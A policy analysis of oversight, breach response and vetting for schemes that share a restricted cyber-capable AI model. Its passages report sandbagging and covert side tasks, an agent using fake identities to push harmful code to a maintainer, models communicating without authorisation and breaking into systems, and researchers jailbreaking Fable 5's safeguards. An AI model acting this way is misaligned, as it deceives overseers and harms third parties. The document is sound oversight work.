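Outside evaluators have often had much less time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week, which is enough to find obvious problems but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They found no outside evaluators who had tried AL3 methods on a closed model.

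The right level of access for a sharing scheme depends on what the overseer wants to know. AL1 is enough to find out what a dishonest member could do through hosted access, provided evaluators test the version that members use. Testing the public version would mostly measure the filters, which the holder relaxes for members.

Evaluators need AL2 to assess the risk from stolen weights, because a thief could retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. A scheme that keeps weights in protected facilities should therefore pay for retraining tests even if none of its members can retrain the model.

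AL3 would help when a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. Evaluators who see only what such a model writes have less reason to trust a low score than those who can also examine its internal activity.

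An auditor with complete access to the model would still need the application files to tell whether the holder had admitted a front company to the trusted group. A sharing scheme therefore has to specify both an assurance level and an access level.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An auditor with excellent access may still write a favourable report if it wants the company to hire it again. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

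Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, often less than it cost to take the measurements.
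3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

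Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. This suggests that the new incentives caused the improvement, not the use of more honest auditors.

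The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme polluters, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. An auditor of AI companies would probably have less effect if nobody could act on its findings.

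Random assignment and central payment should transfer well to AI. A public body could collect a fee from each holder, keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random after removing those with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2, they rely on disclosure, diversified income and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. In Gujarat, formal safeguards did little while plants still chose and paid their auditors, which is a reason to start central payment below AAL-3.

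Repeat checks would need to be more frequent in AI, because there are few leading developers and each auditor would therefore have few clients. If an auditor writes ten false reports and a second team independently checks each with 20% probability, the chance of checking at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the auditor has only two clients and writes a false report for each, the chance is 36%. A second team should therefore check part of almost every audit. The holder should also keep an unaltered copy of the tested model, because otherwise a different result in the second check might only mean that the model had changed.

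Paying for accuracy is harder to copy. Inspectors can measure smoke from a chimney twice, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model could replace a leading virologist. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other. Accuracy bonuses suit questions with checkable answers better, such as whether a reviewer called an applicant's client.

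Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. Other evidence from the second year suggested that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but the researchers expected the parts to reinforce one another. For instance, a fixed fee without repeat checks would let an auditor keep the money and skip the work. We shouldn't expect the same result from an AI scheme that adopted only the cheapest part.

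### The biological risk finding for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, because the model couldn't replace a world-leading specialist. The finding matters for sharing because approved life scientists can use a version of Mythos 5.1 with weaker biology safeguards than the public one.

Anthropic got mixed results when it asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, and reviewers found that it had few original ideas and made errors that only an expert would catch.

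But in another exercise, teams of biologists and experts in using language models planned how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from teams with plant disease specialists and which came from teams with general microbiologists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about its conclusion and kept the expanded biology safeguards it had used for Mythos 5.

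Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't reached the threshold. They objected mainly that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of this finding, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to automate AI research. They also noted that the finding depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test of designing RNA sequences got two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have underestimated the model.

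Anthropic used internal and external experts in its biological and chemical tests. In the system card, published before the review, it said that input from external evaluators contributes to its risk decisions. But the reviewers wanted more outside scrutiny, from an independent assessor who could see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion. As an example, they pointed to work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a recent Anthropic risk report.

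The reviewers' objection is strong because the experts disagreed so much. An employee of the company that wanted to release the model had to decide how much weight to give the chemist who scored it 0. Anthropic (2026) had itself proposed in June that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators. An assessor with AL1 access and the experts' full comments could probably have reviewed this finding within the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

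### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require developers to submit their compliance programmes to outside auditors (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. New York's RAISE Act also requires disclosures.

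In September 2026 California passed two more laws, which regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared they would conflict with national and international standards still in development. The registry would help a sharing scheme find qualified auditors, but it doesn't give those auditors access to what they would need to audit.

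Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to WSGR Data Advisor, this duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Because developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement will have much the same conflict of interest as the one at the plants in Gujarat.

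NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company can therefore make its audit easier by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, which makes it hard for an auditor to find a violation. Some companies have rewritten their frameworks since then, but the weakness remains wherever a company sets its own standard.

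Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations but doesn't specify exactly what access evaluators need. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the code requires, though they acknowledge others could read it differently.

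These rules mainly concern how a holder judges danger and what safeguards it uses. They provide little outside scrutiny of which organisations it admits. A holder could partly fix this by voluntarily adding its vetting rules to its published framework. An Illinois auditor could then presumably check whether the holder had followed them.

### Comparing the possible overseers

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable role |
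|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | Technical skill and freedom to specialise | Need income and access from the companies they judge | Testing, auditing and publishing |
| Government institutes | Secret intelligence and a path to legal powers | Political pressure, and other agencies that want the capability | Checking applicants, ordering corrections and suspending access |
| Industry body | Detailed knowledge of the technology | The holders control it | Developing common tests and secure ways to run them |
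| International agency | Could reassure members and governments abroad | Would need an agreement between countries | Overseeing schemes that cross borders |

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could start oversight soonest, but it would be judging the companies that run it. The Forum could still help by getting its members to agree on how to test for a particular danger, so that auditors could compare the members' models.

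Private auditors have the best chance of keeping up with the technology, provided someone else assigns and supervises them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002. That body decides who may audit companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. An AI version could also run the random draw and the central fund. Government would approve its standards and provide the power to enforce its decisions.

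A purely American overseer may not satisfy foreign governments. Ticong reported that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and other governments might suspect the US government of reserving the best defences for its own companies. An international agency could investigate such complaints. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but no country needs to wait for that before overseeing its own developers.

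### Capture, delay, expertise and leaks

An outside overseer may end up serving the industry. Its staff may hope for jobs at the companies they audit, and random assignment doesn't remove that temptation. Waiting periods before staff move between the overseer and those companies, in either direction, would help, as would checks by a second team that reports to someone else. A government overseer could also serve an intelligence agency that wants to use a capability or keep a flaw secret. The authority that hears appeals should therefore be separate from intelligence agencies and publish the reasons for its decisions wherever it safely can.

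Oversight also takes time. Twenty business days is four weeks, or about 15% of a six-month lead over attackers, which members could otherwise spend finding and fixing flaws. To reduce the delay, evaluators should start with versions from late in training, then check the final version for important changes. A few defenders could use a cyber model under the strictest conditions while testing continues. If the overseer misses its deadline without finding a serious problem, the holder should be free to expand access to vetted members. For a model that might help create a new pathogen, it would be safer to wait until testing is finished.

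There may not be enough experts to do all this. Anthropic's results included ratings from only three chemistry experts, and the most qualified people may already work for or advise AI companies. But much of the work doesn't require rare expertise. An ordinary auditor can check whether a holder called an applicant's client or closed a former employee's account. The overseer can use virologists only to judge danger, and hire them as subcontractors so that one expert can serve several auditors.

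The hardest objection is that an overseer can cause a leak or an accident. Its evaluators may use versions of the model that don't refuse anything, and learn which tricks defeat the filters. In 2026 the UK institute tested models with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that the institute recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project by using fake identities to persuade a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations.

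An overseer should therefore meet at least the same security conditions as the members it checks, including blocked outbound connections during dangerous tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts, limiting each person to the information they need, and keeping the weights on the developer's servers or holding tests on site. Secure computing environments could let evaluators test a model without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing their own questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. For now, the most sensitive tests should take place at the holder's site, on computers that the holder's staff can't watch while the evaluators work.

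## Suspending access and responding to leaks

A leak can start with a member, a contractor or the holder itself, and in the first hours nobody may know which. People who improvise a response at that point can easily do too little or too much, so the holder, the members and the overseer should agree on the steps beforehand.

### The steps after a suspected breach

1. Detect the breach. Software alerts, inspections, worried employees and outside tips can all reveal one. Whoever receives the warning should have to pass it to a named officer the same day.
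2. Cut off access. The holder closes the affected accounts, or the whole organisation's if it can't tell which accounts are safe.
3. Preserve the evidence. The holder stops any automatic deletion of logs and gives a copy to someone outside the affected organisation.
4. Notify the member, the overseer and anyone the intruder may have attacked. A public announcement can wait if it would help the intruder, but the owner of a system under attack needs to know immediately.
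5. Investigate who had access, for how long, what they produced and where it went. The person in charge shouldn't be the one who approved the member.
6. Penalise whoever was at fault, including the holder.
7. Readmit the member on conditions, or expel it.

Cutting off access needs much less proof than a penalty does. Suppose suspending a security firm costs $20,000 a day in lost work, and a real breach would do $1 million of harm a day. Suspension is worthwhile if:

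chance of a breach > $20,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 2%

At that threshold, the holder will suspend many innocent members, so it should treat suspension as a precaution and lift it quickly if the evidence doesn't hold up. Because expulsion can ruin a firm that depends on the model, it should require proof.

Detecting a problem doesn't help if the people who notice it don't report it. According to the *Anthropic Follow-Up Letter* from Rep. Casar's office, an OpenAI team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Casar also asked Anthropic when its staff must report incidents to its leadership, the government and the people affected. A sharing agreement should specify this for every member.

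The first search of the logs may miss something too. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, it had an AI agent scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR, the company noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 2% of which went to a second review. That search found no other incident as serious. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts only because an outsider had requested records, so investigators should share records with the overseer before they close a case.

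### What the holder can still recall

| What the member received | What the holder can stop | What it can't get back | What can still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | Unfinished and future work | Reports and exploits already delivered | Patching the flaws they describe |
| Hosted access | New requests | Saved replies | Using the logs to find and warn likely targets |
| Weights inside a protected facility | Work on site, if the holder or a trusted operator controls it | Any copy that has left the building | Searching drives and traffic records for signs of copying |
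| Full copy of the weights | Updates and technical support | The model | Speeding up defences against everything the model can do |
| Early warning of a flaw | Future warnings | What the recipients have read | Releasing the patch sooner |

With hosted access, the holder can give defenders a list of the flaws an intruder found, but only if someone kept the requests and replies. A member exempt from data retention has to produce that list itself. If the weights leak, as LLaMA's did, no such list exists, because the thief can keep finding new flaws in private.

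### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in through the environment of an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Someone who worked for a contractor appears to have helped, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

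The public learned of this two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the group backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor. The phrase "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic hadn't discovered the problem itself.

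The access lasted at least those two weeks, and the group reportedly still had it when the story came out (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). VKTR later reported that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities.

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group built simple websites with the model and didn't use it for cybersecurity. If so, they probably did little harm, but they would also have been hard to catch, because a filter that looks for cyberattacks isn't designed to flag someone making a website. To find such people, the holder has to check who is using the model as well as what they ask it, for example by comparing every active account with the list of approved users.

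David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people across the 40 or so companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have got in, but he inferred this from how easily the forum had done it. In this case, though, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so admitting fewer members wouldn't have removed it. Contractors should have to meet the same security conditions as members, and Anthropic should be responsible for the contractors it chooses.

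The case also shows why a holder should suspend deletion of records on the day it receives a credible report, even if it doubts the report is true. Under the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June, it would normally have deleted the records of 7 April on 7 May, 16 days after Bloomberg's report. Its filters might not have flagged requests to build a website, so those records probably wouldn't have qualified for longer storage.

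Holders should decide in advance which public bodies to notify. Tech Brew reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical US systems, had no access to Mythos at the time. If the group had attacked a power company, the agency would have had to advise the victim about a model it had never used.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives vetted security firms details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the public hears about them, so that the firms can have protections ready for their customers. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some have also received proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack using the flaw.

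Two days after Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2012, it learned that code for attacking unpatched computers was public. The code could crash a machine but not take it over. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details of the code appeared to match what the company had told MAPP members. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which indicated its source.

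About seven weeks after the leak, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft also tightened its controls. It didn't say how it had identified the firm. A marker shared by every copy can show that a leak came from Microsoft's material but not which member leaked it. A holder that gives each member a slightly different copy could find the source faster, although someone might have stolen that copy from an innocent member.

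The second case is less clear. In May 2025, a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft told MAPP members about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attackers trying to exploit them on 7 July. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported that this timing led some experts to blame a rogue member. Microsoft attributed at least some of the attacks to Beijing, which denied involvement.

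The timing is suspicious, but attackers may have found the flaw independently or learned of it some other way after the contest. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* also reports that Microsoft's first patch was incomplete. That helps to explain why attacks continued, but it can't explain the attempts on 7 July, the day before the patch came out.

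| Year | Established | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Microsoft found that a member had broken its agreement, and expelled it | Whether the firm leaked the details on purpose, and how the code became public |
| 2025 | Attacks began within two weeks of the first notice to members | Whether any member leaked the details, and if so which one |

Microsoft restricted some members in July 2025 without publicly accusing any of them. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the limits apply in countries, including China, where firms must report flaws to their governments. Paganini (2025) reported in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* that firms there now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code.

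There were good reasons for concern even without proof of a leak. The Wire China's *Microsoft’s Hacking Headache* (2025) cites research showing that China's foreign intelligence service can see any flaw that firms report under Chinese rules. It also found that 12 of the 19 Chinese companies in MAPP were publicly listed as "technical support units" for the state.

Microsoft's restriction was a sensible precaution. It reduced what a government could obtain through a member while still letting Chinese firms give their customers some protection. But it also affected the seven companies that weren't on the state's list. Microsoft declined to disclose the status of its investigation, so firms under suspicion had no public finding that could clear them. The restriction may become less useful as AI improves, because a model that can write exploits may need only the written description of a vulnerability.

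### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either version. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

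| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small group of vetted partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved companies and institutions | No customers |
| 1 July | The approved group, with talks continuing about other partners | The public |

News organisations that saw Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on Bloomberg's copy, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts can be accurate if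 Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to show that it existed. Anthropic likewise complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, bypassing the safeguards added almost no risk.

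Amazon's report also can't explain why the government suspended Mythos 5. The vetted partners had permission to use the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block, so bypassing those safeguards gave them nothing new. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) offers another possible reason, an unnamed source's claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. A real intrusion would justify immediately shutting down at least the affected accounts, but the report was unconfirmed.

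Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The government reportedly gave it 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. That might be enough time to close a few accounts, but not to check the nationality of everyone using a public product. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models. But about 200 firms lost access to Mythos, as IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports, although none had publicly been found to have done anything wrong.

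On 26 June the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick listed them in an annex to a second letter but didn't publish the criteria for choosing them, so a water company left off the list couldn't tell whether officials distrusted it, considered it unimportant or had forgotten it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could also change the list "at any time".

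The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "circumstances change", according to Cyber Security News (2026). The first condition is reasonable because Anthropic can keep its commitments. The second could cover almost anything, so neither Anthropic nor its members can plan around it.

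### The government's case and its critics

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such evaluations. He also said the order didn't need an interagency review. It was an "is-informed letter", a private notice that tells a company it needs an export licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve such letters.

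There is a good argument for such a fast procedure. A foreign intelligence service with access to a model that finds unknown flaws can save more exploits every day, and nobody can take them back. A review by several departments might take longer than the theft. Axios reported that the administration also said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. The pressure produced some results. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

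But the same government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic reported that the government's testers later judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public can't tell what changed in the three days after the release, because the government hasn't published its evaluation. If it has secret evidence, an independent reviewer should be able to see it.

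SecureBio argues that officials improvised, and criticises them for conveying their concerns through informal back-channel talks instead of an established process. It expects improvisation to be much more dangerous when a model crosses a similar threshold in biology, where risks are harder to measure and a pathogen can spread by itself. SecureBio wants access to models for independent evaluators, standard tests that make results comparable, and a national system for controlling who can use dangerous biological abilities. It develops such tests itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but better evidence would have helped in June. SecureBio acknowledges that tests wouldn't settle who may declare an emergency or what should happen next.

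The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Before June, the Commerce Department had consistently held that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

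Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under their draft, a jailbreak's score would depend on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared score would give governments a better basis for acting, provided someone other than the model's developer assigns it.

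### A scale of penalties

A scheme that can only warn or expel its members will probably let serious breaches go with a warning and sometimes put a firm out of business over a minor one. The suggested scale of penalties below assumes that members have paid a deposit.

| Breach | Immediate step | Penalty if proved | Return to normal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed duty with no outside access, such as leaving an old account open | Close the account | Written warning and another inspection | Access continues |
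| Carelessness that lets an outsider in | Suspend the affected users | Loss of part of the deposit and a lower user limit for six months | After an independent check of the repair |
| Hiding a breach, altering logs or refusing an inspection | Suspend the organisation | Loss of the whole deposit and a year's exclusion | New application, starting at the lowest tier |
| Deliberate onward sharing or an illegal attack | Suspend the organisation | Expulsion, damages and a report to the police | None for the people responsible; the organisation may reapply after three years under new management |
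| No breach, but a government could compel access | Reduce what the member receives | None | When the law or the ownership changes |

Hangzhou DPTech would belong in the second or fourth row, depending on whether it leaked the details on purpose. The Chinese firms that Microsoft restricted in 2025 belong in the last row unless someone proves that one of them leaked. If an employee breaks the rules deliberately, the employer shouldn't automatically lose its membership, especially if it trained its staff, kept proper logs and reported the breach itself. Holding the employer responsible for everything would give it a strong reason to hide what its employee did.

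A member that discovers its own mistake and considers only money will report it only if that costs less than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. The scheme should publish a large discount on penalties for prompt reporting, for example by letting the member keep its deposit and charging only for the repair.

Researchers who find a way past the safeguards and report it privately shouldn't face any penalty. In June 2026 Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Members should have the same protection, because they are well placed to find such problems and might otherwise worry about losing access.

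Penalties have to apply to the holder as well. Anthropic's own contractor let strangers use Mythos Preview for two weeks. If the contractor had worked for a member, Anthropic could have suspended that member, but no member could suspend Anthropic. The overseer should be able to fine the holder, or stop it from admitting new members until it has fixed the problem.

### The minimum of fair process

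Within 24 hours, a suspended member should get written reasons that identify the rule it may have broken, the accounts involved and the main evidence. If some of the evidence is secret, a lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance should be able to see it on the member's behalf. Knowing the reasons also helps an honest member fix the problem. Anthropic could start work on a new filter only once it knew which technique had worried the government.

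Every suspension needs an end date. Fourteen days is a reasonable limit, after which the member regains access unless the overseer finds enough evidence to extend the suspension. Governments should be able to act without notice in an emergency, but their orders should expire too. Under a 14-day limit, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June unless an independent authority or a court had renewed it. A government that lifts an order should have to show new evidence or a broken commitment before reimposing it.

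The member should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision and get an answer within about a week. Access would stay suspended during the appeal, because restoring it automatically would also restore it for a thief. The person hearing the appeal should be able to order partial access. If the holder or the government was wrong, it should correct the record with everyone it notified. Otherwise, a security firm may lose clients over an unsupported accusation.

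Organisations that defend hospitals, power grids and banks can't stop work while others argue about a suspension. The holder and the overseer should agree in advance on a list of these organisations, using published criteria, and plan a fallback for each. A listed member that is clearly not involved in the breach can keep using the model with closer monitoring and fewer users. If the member may be compromised, the holder or another vetted firm can run the model for it and deliver only finished patches.

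The government restored access first to organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but only after two weeks, about 8% of a six-month lead over attackers. With a list of these defenders and a way to switch off access by organisation, Anthropic could have asked on 12 June to keep them connected while it closed everyone else's accounts. The list should include foreign defenders too, because a hospital in Canada needs a patched server as much as one in Texas does, and attackers who break into one may learn how to break into the other.

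## Weighing a small trusted group against many open reviewers

A scheme that keeps attackers out also keeps out people who would have found faults the members miss. The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for letting everyone look. In *Release Early, Release Often*, part of his account of how volunteers built the Linux operating system, he wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called this Linus's Law after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. His more careful version, in *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, is that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly understand almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

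Torvalds disagreed with part of this. He told Raymond that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond replied that both tend to happen fast. In 2026 AI models made flaws far easier to find but left them about as hard to fix, so the value of extra reviewers depends heavily on whether they would find flaws or fix them.

### Examining the model and using it on other software

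Wider access to an AI model has two benefits. More people can examine the model itself, looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards or for signs that it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. They can also use the model to examine other things, such as the software that runs a hospital.

Linus's Law applies less well to open AI models than to Linux. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way, so people who download a model learn about it mainly by experimenting. Open release brings in more people to find a model's faults, but it also makes those faults harder to fix. If a reviewer finds a prompt that makes a published model explain how to produce a toxin, the developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Whoever hosts a model can correct it for all users at once.

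A holder can also let the public test safeguards while giving only a trusted group the full capability. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anyone could test the safeguards on Fable, the public model, as Amazon's researchers did, but only vetted partners could use Mythos's full cyber ability on software.

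### How group size changes the odds

Suppose each member of a group has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw and a 0.1% chance of leaking the capability. If members work independently, the formula used earlier for leaked weights gives both results for a group of n:

chance that someone finds the flaw = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Members | Someone finds the flaw | At least one leak |
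|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Expanding the group from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of finding the flaw by 34 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 13. Expanding it from 200 to 1,000 raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than two points and the chance of a leak by 45. Open release gives everyone the capability from the first day, which is equivalent to a 100% chance of a leak.

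The best group size depends on how bad a leak would be. If a leak would do as much harm as finding the flaw would do good, the group should stop growing at about 156 members. If it would do ten times as much harm, the group should stop at about 36, and if it would do more than twenty times as much, the holder shouldn't admit anyone. A hosted scheme can admit many more members than one that hands out copies, because the holder can cancel a leaked login.

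These figures assume that reviewers are independent, hard-working and equally good, and real reviewers aren't. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone in the group because the members all share the same tools or training. Alternatively, suppose that only one member in ten ever looks for flaws.

| Assumption | 50 members | 200 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, active reviewers | 64% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
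| 30% of flaws invisible to all of them | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| Only one member in ten looks | 10% | 33% | 87% |

If members share blind spots, growing the group from 200 to 1,000 adds about one point. Adding a few reviewers who work differently would help more than adding hundreds who work the same way. Idle members make the group less safe, because they find no flaws and someone can still steal their logins. If one member in ten is active, the group of 200 finds about as many flaws as a group of 20 but has the leak risk of 200.

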